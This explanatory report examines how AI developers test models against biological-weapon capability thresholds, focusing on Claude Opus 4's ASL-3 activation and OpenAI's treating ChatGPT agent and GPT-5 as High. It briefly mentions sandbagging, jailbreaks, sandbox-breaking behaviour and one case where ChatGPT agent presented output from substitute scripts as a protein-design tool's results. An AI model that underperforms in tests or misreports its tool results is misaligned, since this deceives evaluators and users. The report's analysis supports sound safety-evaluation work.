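# Why evidence of dangerous AI capability can stay ambiguous until late

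## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and how a model is tested against it

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer of an AI model has to put stronger safeguards in place. Developers worry most about models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or automate the research that leads to better AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it has reached a threshold, but the results are often unclear.

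### The if-then idea

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and named it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy's principle as a conditional, or if-then, commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, for instance in the biology needed to make weapons, the company must apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. In 2023 language models were little more than chat windows, and nobody knew when the dangerous abilities would arrive. Under a conditional commitment, the company doesn't pay for the safeguards until it needs them, and people who think the danger is decades away can accept the commitment as easily as those who expect it next year. But the commitment only works if someone can tell when a model has exceeded the specified level.

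OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a document. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give one to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document to address those laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

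The safeguards on the "then" side vary by company. Anthropic sorts them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default for all its models until May 2025. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at Critical needs them during development too. In 2025 OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had worked out what safeguards would suffice.

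Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) calls its danger levels Critical Capability Levels. The company also sets an earlier alert threshold, which warns that a model may reach the danger level before the next round of tests. A model that reaches this threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan.

### Thresholds worded as effects in the world

The three companies define their biology thresholds in similar words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, sets the threshold at a model that could "significantly assist" people with only a basic grounding in science or engineering to acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" assistance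 is help that the novices would not have had without the model. Google DeepMind sets its threshold at a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", meaning laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, and thereby substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

These sentences all compare what a person can do with a model to what the same person can do without it, rather than describing the model itself. Testing Anthropic's threshold directly would require recruiting people with no special expertise, giving them all funding and up to a year, giving half of them the model, and seeing who ended up with a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Even the comparison group would be difficult to set up, because Anthropic compares against the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI against the tools of 2021, and researchers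 can't give volunteers the internet as it was in those years.

Anthropic acknowledges in footnotes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. Google DeepMind writes that it chose its levels to be conservative and that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

None of the three sentences contains a number for how much help counts as "significant". Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies got less than a quarter of the available marks for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Those industries set a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low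 scores may be natural in such a young field. One defence of the vagueness is that the details can be sensitive. Anthropic treats its more specific list of worrying abilities this way, which is reasonable, but outsiders then cannot check a verdict against the list.

The wording has not become much more precise over time. The corresponding threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, but it still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic adds that it cannot specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may not last, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026)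 reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

### The tests, from cheap to expensive

No one can observe the effect itself, so evaluators look for signs of it. The cheapest method is a set of questions with known answers. A computer can ask and grade the questions automatically, so a developer can run them on every new model. OpenAI has used questions on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, including questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work.

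In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a web browser or a computer on which it can run code, and has to reach a goal through many steps of its own. In its biological testing, OpenAI checks whether a model can work directly with relevant tools, for example to order materials online. For automated AI research, Anthropic looked at software engineering jobs that would take a human expert two to eight hours. An agent task shows whether a model can act on what it knows and recover from its own mistakes, which a quiz can't.

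In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A virologist might spend days asking a model for help with a difficult procedure, then judge whether the advice would have worked. The specialist can catch an answer that sounds right but would fail in the lab. However, the result is one person's judgement, and two experts may disagree about whether the same advice would have enabled a novice to succeed.

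The most expensive method is the human uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and compare their results. The uplift is the difference or ratio between those results. This design comes closest to the companies' written thresholds because it measures what people achieve rather than what a model knows. Trials in a real laboratory also take months. Anthropic supported one and complained that such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish.

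Companies use the cheaper methods first. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", OpenAI's term for more expensive work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because better models now come out too often for a full investigation each time.

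All of these methods rely on proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that evaluators use in place of the dangerous one. Volunteers in an uplift trial might grow a harmless microbe with techniques that a weapon-maker would also need. The value of the result depends on how closely the proxy matches the real task, which evaluators usually can't check. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from eleven countries, lists the inability of research benchmarks to capture real-world complexity as a main obstacle to good testing. A poor match can make a model seem either more or less dangerous than it is. A model may correctly answer questions about a procedure that novices would still botch in practice, or it may fail an artificial exercise and yet help a patient person who asks it fifty follow-up questions.

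### Getting the model to try

A low score is informative only if the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can. This is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, better tools, several attempts and sometimes extra training. Publicly available models also refuse many dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, so developers test versions that hardly ever refuse. Anthropic reasons that attackers may find a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals) or steal the weights, so it tests models without the safety training that could hide an ability. OpenAI also tests a version with a negligible rate of refusals, at its most capable settings. It tailors elicitation to the access that attackers would have. If the company plans to release the weights, which would let anyone retrain the model, its evaluators should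 retrain it too.

Even so, elicitation is never clearly finished, because someone may later find a better prompt. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic asked its evaluators to forecast informally how much the scores would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full assessment, and acknowledged that such estimates were very difficult.

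A model may also perform significantly differently in a test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI lists this problem among its research topics as sandbagging. Where OpenAI cannot overcome it, the company proposes to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

### Capability, propensity and risk

Removing the refusals makes sense because the thresholds concern capability, which is what a model can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure but declines nearly every time someone asks has the capability and a low propensity. Low propensity offers little protection against misuse by outsiders, since a determined attacker will look for a request that gets through. It matters more when the worry is that a model will do harm on its own initiative. Anthropic, writing about the danger that an AI system might sabotage the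 work of the people who rely on it, treats evidence that a model is unable to do so as separate from evidence that it is not inclined to.

A model's risk depends on more than its capabilities. Song and colleagues describe the aim of risk assessment as understanding how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends partly on how many people want to cause the harm, what else they would need, who has access to the model, and whether filters or human monitors would stop them. A very capable model that only a few vetted scientists can use may pose less risk than a weaker one whose weights anybody can download. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI accordingly asks at each stage, from training to public release, whether its combined protections are enough given the model's capabilities and who can access it.

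Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can base the case that a model is safe on inability (the model can't cause the harm), control (safeguards would prevent the harm) or alignment (the model is unlikely to try). While the inability argument holds, the developer doesn't have to show that the safeguards work or that the model is aligned. A capability threshold marks roughly the point at which the inability argument stops holding.

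### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A rule-out evaluation is a test that a dangerous model would almost surely pass, so failing it is good evidence of safety. For example, a model that can't answer questions about practical laboratory biology is unlikely to coach a novice through the work. Anthropic used its software tasks the same way. If a model could not do a wide range of tasks lasting two to eight hours, the company would conclude that it could not automate AI research either.

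Passing such a test proves much less, because a good textbook also contains the answers to the biology quiz and does not turn its readers into weapon-makers. Good evidence of danger requires a rule-in evaluation, a test that a harmless model would almost surely fail. A study would come close to this if novices with a model completed a demanding series of laboratory procedures and novices with only the internet hardly ever did.

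A model is in the middle zone between the two when it passes the easy tests, so its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the capability, but no harder test has shown that it is dangerous. Anthropic named this the "zone of ambiguity" in 2026 and gave biology as the example. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high. In a 2025 footnote, Anthropic had already warned of a possibly substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk.

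Many test results fall in that middle zone, where a developer can make two errors. A false alarm puts heavy safeguards on a harmless model, which costs money and hinders biologists with legitimate questions. A missed danger makes a model that could help a weapon-maker available to anyone who wants it. OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning tests that seldom raise a false alarm and seldom miss a dangerous model. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to prespecified tests because it thought such tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious. Moving the pass mark makes one error less likely but the other more likely. Reducing both takes a better test, and the better tests are slow and expensive.

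## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: safeguards activated because danger could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Its tests had not ruled out that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, and under Anthropic's rules that was enough to apply the safeguards, even though the company had not established that the model could give such help.

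### A decision made partly in advance

Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model), the company judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. At Anthropic, one internal team tests the model and writes a report, a second team looks for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The first results for 3.7 Sonnet were complicated enough that the two teams went back and forth several times before the company reached its judgment.

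The results were close. People who used 3.7 Sonnet to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.1 times as high as people with only the internet, and Anthropic regarded anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable. The model's score of 69.7% on a long virology task was inconclusive, because Anthropic would have ruled the danger out below 50% and ruled it in above 80%. But nobody in the planning trial produced a convincing plan without critical mistakes. Anthropic cleared the model but warned of "a substantial probability" that the next one would need ASL-3.

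After that launch, the company decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model even if it hadn't yet determined that the safeguards were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to make mistakes at first and wanted to start fixing them early. So the Opus 4 results were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic had built most of the safeguards by then and was already inclined to use them, which makes the case weaker evidence of what it would do if ambiguous results arrived when it had no safeguards ready.

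Under Anthropic's rule, an unclear test result leads to stronger safeguards. When it activated them for Opus 4, the company explained that a model needs the higher standard if it has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. If the rule had required proof of danger, Opus 4 could have been released under ASL-2 with the same test results.

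The rule is imprecise because Anthropic gives no number for "sufficiently". Two people could accept every score for Opus 4 and still disagree about whether the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched alongside Opus 4, at ASL-2, although some of its scores also fell in the middle zone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action", because Anthropic was still testing and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave the same account to Perrigo of *TIME* in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, only that it was close enough that the company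 couldn't rule it out. He also said that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to make a pandemic virus with the model's help. The two remarks are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would have quite a different idea of what Anthropic had found from a reader who saw only the second.

### The planning trial

Anthropic tied its conclusion most directly to a human uplift trial. It hired outside participants through two contracting firms, put them in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed, including its extended reasoning and research tools. Nobody got hints on how to use the software. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main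 steps.

The control group scored an average of 25% ± 13%. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one critical error, a mistake that would have made the plan fail.

Anthropic had worked out beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

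That was probably reasonable, because each group had so few people that different participants could easily have produced a different ratio. The size of that chance variation depends on what the ± sign means, which Anthropic doesn't say. If it is a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, then each average is uncertain by about 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 percentage points. That is 7% of the Opus 4 group's average but 17% of the control group's, because the control group's average is so low. Together they make the ratio uncertain by roughly 19%, mostly because of the control group, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.6 (author's calculation). The interval includes 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was below the acceptable limit. The whole interval is also well below 5, so the trial did not show danger either.

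Other readings of the ± sign make the interval wider. If it marks a 95% margin around each average, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. For Sonnet 4, the first set of assumptions gives an interval of about 1.15 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8 (also the author's calculations). That fits Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently, but the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

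The scoring rubric was another source of error, besides chance. Deloitte changed its rubric between the two rounds of testing, and when Anthropic applied the new rubric to 3.7 Sonnet, that model's uplift fell from about 2.1 times to 1.53. That drop of about 0.57 is twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 line. The new figure for 3.7 Sonnet also makes Opus 4 look like a much bigger improvement on its predecessor than the old figure would have. Anthropic has not published the rubric, so outsiders can't judge which version was better.

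### A danger mark that may have been out of reach

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that the upper limit, five times a baseline of 25%, is 125%. That makes sense only if a score can exceed 100%, and Anthropic does not say whether it can.

If scores are capped at 100%, no model could have reached either of Anthropic's marks for significant risk, which were an uplift of 5 times and a gain of 0.8. Even if every participant who used the model had written a perfect plan, the uplift over the 25% baseline would have been 4 times and the gain 0.75 (author's calculation). Both results would have fallen between "acceptable" and "significant". An uplift of 5 times would be possible only if the control group averaged 20% or less.

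"Raw uplift" may not mean the simple difference between the two scores, though. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided that difference by the score of the group with the model. On that formula, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5, so the two thresholds would be the same and still out of reach. The 3.7 Sonnet card suggests another reading. There, Anthropic had committed in advance to treating an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability. If the 0.8 in the later card is that 80%, a model could reach it, and Opus 4's group fell 17 points short.

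The ratio was so high because Anthropic took the figures of 2.8 and 5 from its analysis of a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, practical skill and persistence. A written plan is a much weaker stand-in for real-world success. Anthropic kept similar limits for the written trial to be cautious about clearing a model, but only the lower limit matters for that purpose. Its card also describes human uplift trials as the typical way to rule a danger in. If the limits are read strictly, this trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not have shown that a model was dangerous.

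### The other biology tests

The virology tasks came closest to showing danger. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science, as agent tasks that require a model to complete a long process with every part correct. Anthropic used the same 50% and 80% thresholds as it had for 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.72 on the second, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635.

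On one of the two tasks, Opus 4 passed the mark that Anthropic had set for ruling danger in. Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern. This is defensible, because the 0.83 was the best of five attempts, and a novice with five different answers may not know which one is right. Anthropic makes the same argument about another test in the card, a set of creative biology questions on which Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 answers. There the company treated the average as the fairer measure, since an attacker couldn't check the answers. But counting the best attempt is a sensible precaution when the aim is to find out what a model can do at all, and a developer that sets a rule-in mark for a best-of-five score should have an explanation ready when a model passes it. Anthropic gives no such explanation in the public card.

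Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both tasks, so Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger for that model either from those scores alone. It cleared the model based on the rest of the evidence, including Sonnet 4's lower uplift in the planning trial. That may well have been the right decision, but it means that a score in the middle zone could lead to either level of safeguards, depending on how Anthropic weighed the other evidence.

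Expert red-teaming also had mixed results. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models for three days and saw substantially greater risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. But it did badly in other important areas, and both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

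Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, against 18 for its predecessor, 3.7 Sonnet, and a pass mark of 27. The similar scores are weaker evidence that little had changed than they first appear. Anthropic's earlier card had given 3.7 Sonnet 17 questions, so the one-question drop is about the size of the discrepancy between two reports on the same model. Human experts also graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic warned that the scores were not very reliable. The result is still some evidence that Opus 4 was below the pass mark, since even a generous allowance for grading errors would leave it far short of 27.

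The remaining tests added little evidence. Opus 4 beat the human baseline on several question sets that earlier models had largely mastered, so those scores could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. In a multi-stage SecureBio test, every model passed some stages but none completed the task.

Anthropic was more confident in ruling out the need for ASL-4, which it must do before releasing a model under ASL-3. At the time, ASL-4 concerned models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. An outside expert spent two days with Opus 4 and found it about as useful as 3.7 Sonnet for designing new threats. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold. The creative biology scores were also close to the previous model's, but Anthropic counted this as only weak evidence. It noted that such comparisons have a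 "frog-boiling effect", in which small improvements from one model to the next can add up to crossing an important threshold without any single step looking large.

### Whether the evidence justified the decision

A sceptic can make a good case from these results that Opus 4 posed little danger. Every participant's plan contained a fatal error, and the experts found serious mistakes. All of the work was also on paper, so it did not test the hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment that making a weapon requires. Anthropic conceded much of this. It did not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

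Ho and Berg took these objections seriously but still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests did not give strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. However, they thought this was largely because the tests were not very informative, and that the tests did show the danger was plausible.

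Ho and Berg also offered tentative answers to the sceptics. Virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and some practical know-how can be put into words, so a model can pass it on. Quite a few people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg thought that only physical trials could properly address the objections. Even those might mislead. A trial that supplies a working laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, while one that ends after a few weeks may understate what someone with more time and motivation could do.

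If the tests had been good enough to detect a dangerous model, the failed plans would be fairly strong evidence that Opus 4 was safe. Ho and Berg doubted that the tests were that good, and the small groups, the shifting rubric and the confusing danger marks in the planning trial support their doubt. If the tests were too weak, the lack of proof reveals little about the model, and a rule that requires the developer to show a margin of safety will require safeguards. Anthropic applied its rule soundly. Whether the rule is too strict remains an open question, since a company that tests less thoroughly might never come to doubt that its model is safe.

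Few of Anthropic's competitors were in a position to have the same doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. They considered o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. Other companies may have had models that summer whose danger was just as unclear, without publishing anything that would show it.

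### What became of the provisional finding

Anthropic had said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards, but it does not appear to have published a final verdict. When it revised the system card in July and September 2025, it corrected some figures unrelated to biology and kept the statement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) still described the activation as precautionary. It added that in the planning trial, people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group, though nobody avoided them entirely. It also disclosed that a pilot Anthropic ran in 2024, with eight people in a real laboratory, had found no sign of uplift. The participants without a model did surprisingly well, which left little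 room for a model to help. Because the protocols were basic and the group was tiny, the pilot did little to settle whether models provide uplift. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, the threshold in dispute was the next one up. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy with new categories, which are described in *CB Threat Models*, a page of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. CB-1 covers known weapons and is nearly the old ASL-3 threshold without nuclear and radiological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. According to *Section 2* of the same notes, the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

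The notes describe Mythos Preview as having "likely crossed" the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic usually says that it *treats* a model as having CB-1 capabilities. It used that wording for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, for Claude Opus 5 in July, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Treating a model as dangerous is a decision about safeguards and doesn't require proof that a novice could succeed. This position is firmer than the one in 2025, because Anthropic no longer presents the safeguards as something it might soon withdraw, but it falls short of the confirmation that the 2025 card seemed to promise. Also in June 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5's help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons to be limited, which shows how much doubt remained about weaker models.

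Meanwhile, CB-2 became the harder threshold to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had recently changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold originally described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By late May 2026 it required that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Under that wording, a model could greatly speed up a team of experts and still fall below the threshold if it could not replace them.

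Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, and it may be what the company always meant. But the finding for Mythos 5 fits the new wording much better than the old. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the policy changes since its previous report.

Later models stayed below CB-2 on similar grounds. Anthropic had found several weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying, and it reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. These reasons are more specific than those Anthropic gave for its doubts in May 2025, because they identify where the model falls short of a human specialist. They are also hard to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the assessment depended on labour-intensive tests and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated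 from May 2026.

Some evidence has also come from actual use. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. This is the company's own account, and it involves trained scientists, so it is more relevant to concerns about expert teams than to the concerns about novices that Anthropic had when it released Opus 4.

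Anthropic has kept its biological safeguards in the meantime. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Claude Fable 5.2, the company's new general-access model, still blocked most biology research tasks and passed those requests to the older Opus 5. Organisations can apply through a life sciences verification programme for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model but looser restrictions.

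## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, summer 2025: treated as High in biology without definitive evidence

OpenAI reached a similar position two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and work through a long task by itself. This was the first release to which OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework requires at the High level in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is how the company defines High. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5 three weeks later.

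### Small steps added together

In June, before ChatGPT agent came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach High soon. When OpenAI released the agent and treated it as High, it wrote that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several improvements, each of which might look minor, could together move a model past the threshold. It did not cite a test that ChatGPT agent had passed and earlier models had failed.

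Anthropic had worried about the same "frog-boiling effect". The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't set a threshold, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI acted in July and not in April, when it released its o3 model.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI used four sets of questions to look for High capability. On several of them, it tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had trained not to refuse.

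One set of questions requires long answers about the five stages of making a biological weapon. ChatGPT agent and o3 with web browsing both scored above 20% on every stage. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison and doesn't explain what a score of 20% means.

Another set, from SecureBio, has 350 virology questions about fixing failed experiments. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. Every model, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%, so beating that average could not show that a model had reached High.

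OpenAI also gave models 108 published laboratory procedures, each with a serious error added, and asked how to fix them. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model, but below the 42% scored by the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3, just above that median. After OpenAI did more to stop models from finding the answers online, o3's score fell below the median.

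The last set covers tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by doing the work. All the models beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the experts' score when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.

ChatGPT agent was therefore clearly ahead of other models on only one of the four sets, and it still did worse than a typical scientist on that set. OpenAI also asked experts from Signature Science to see whether the model could help design new weapons, which is relevant to the Critical level. They found that it could summarise the literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

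### What outside experts found

The strongest sign of progress came from SecureBio. Eight of its staff tried the helpful-only version and found it better than o3 at tasks that required finding and combining several sources, and about as good otherwise. They thought this improvement gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that require searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the two models were equally good and SecureBio asked each question once, ChatGPT agent would still get four or more right about one time in 20 (author's calculation). The improvement is probably real, but these were questions where o3 was weak and web search would help, so the result can't show how much better ChatGPT agent was overall.

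SecureBio's other results were mixed. ChatGPT agent failed the 15 virology questions that o3 also found hard. It scored below o3 on two other sets, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after only about 15 seconds of reasoning. It partly succeeded on a task about obtaining a pathogen and got past an error that had stopped earlier models. When it couldn't install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

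OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It performed like a specialist on knowledge questions but was less reliable when it had to use tools. The experts thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

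These are signs of real uplift, but mostly for people who aren't novices, and OpenAI's definition of High concerns novices. The experts did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice, but nobody tested such a person.

### The novice study

OpenAI ran one experiment with novices, to test the safeguards rather than what the model could do without them. Contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They had search engines for one quiz and a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent for the other. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the model and 36.9% with it.

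OpenAI then tested whether the model's effect was larger than a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Neither result was significant (p = 0.95 for abrin and p = 0.99 for anthrax).

These p-values are so close to 1 that they are more informative than many non-significant results, which may only reflect a study too small to detect a real effect. If OpenAI had tested whether the effect was *smaller* than 0.6, the p-values would have been about 0.05 and 0.01, which is fairly good evidence that it was. But on these quizzes a *d* of 0.6 is a gain of roughly 14 to 16 percentage points, so a smaller benefit is still possible. For abrin, the published margins allow anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15 (author's calculations).

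OpenAI later cites the study as showing that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", a stronger claim than the result supports. The study also can't show whether the model belongs at High, because a dangerous model with effective filters could produce the same scores.

### GPT-5: the same label on flatter results

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again said that the company lacked definitive evidence and described the model as still "on the cusp". This time OpenAI gave a different reason for treating the model as High, saying it did so "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

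GPT-5's test results added little reason to treat it as High in biology. o3 still had the highest score on the tacit-knowledge questions, and ChatGPT agent had the highest on the questions about published procedures. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on a harder set that OpenAI had added about unpublished procedures. SecureBio found the two models similar. On its virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6%. On questions about human pathogens, GPT-5 scored 53.7% and o3 58.3%.

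SecureBio's figures also show how hard elicitation is. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 42.9% on the pathogen questions, almost 11 percentage points below the ordinary version, so removing the refusals seems to have taken away more ability than it uncovered.

It's hard to see why o3 didn't belong at High if GPT-5 did. OpenAI probably treated GPT-5 as High because it had already built the safeguards and saw no point in removing them just before it expected to need them, not because it thought GPT-5 was more dangerous than o3. Anthropic had reasoned in much the same way about Claude Opus 4.

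### What follows from "treat as High"

A model that OpenAI treats as High needs the same standard of protection as one it has found to be High, even though OpenAI has not determined whether the model has High capability.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology and found its safeguards sufficient. By November 2026, OpenAI was saying that another internal body, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may also oversee such decisions.

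OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse any help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed practical help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology, and a second model decides whether the user may see the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the content it should have blocked. About 35% of what it flagged was acceptable, but OpenAI tolerated these false alarms to reduce the number of misses. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with weapons and may report extreme cases to the police.

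The High label doesn't determine which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model aimed at life scientists and trained to answer sophisticated biology questions. OpenAI did not block unsafe answers in real time and relied mainly on vetting the organisations that could use the model. The advisory group approved that plan too.

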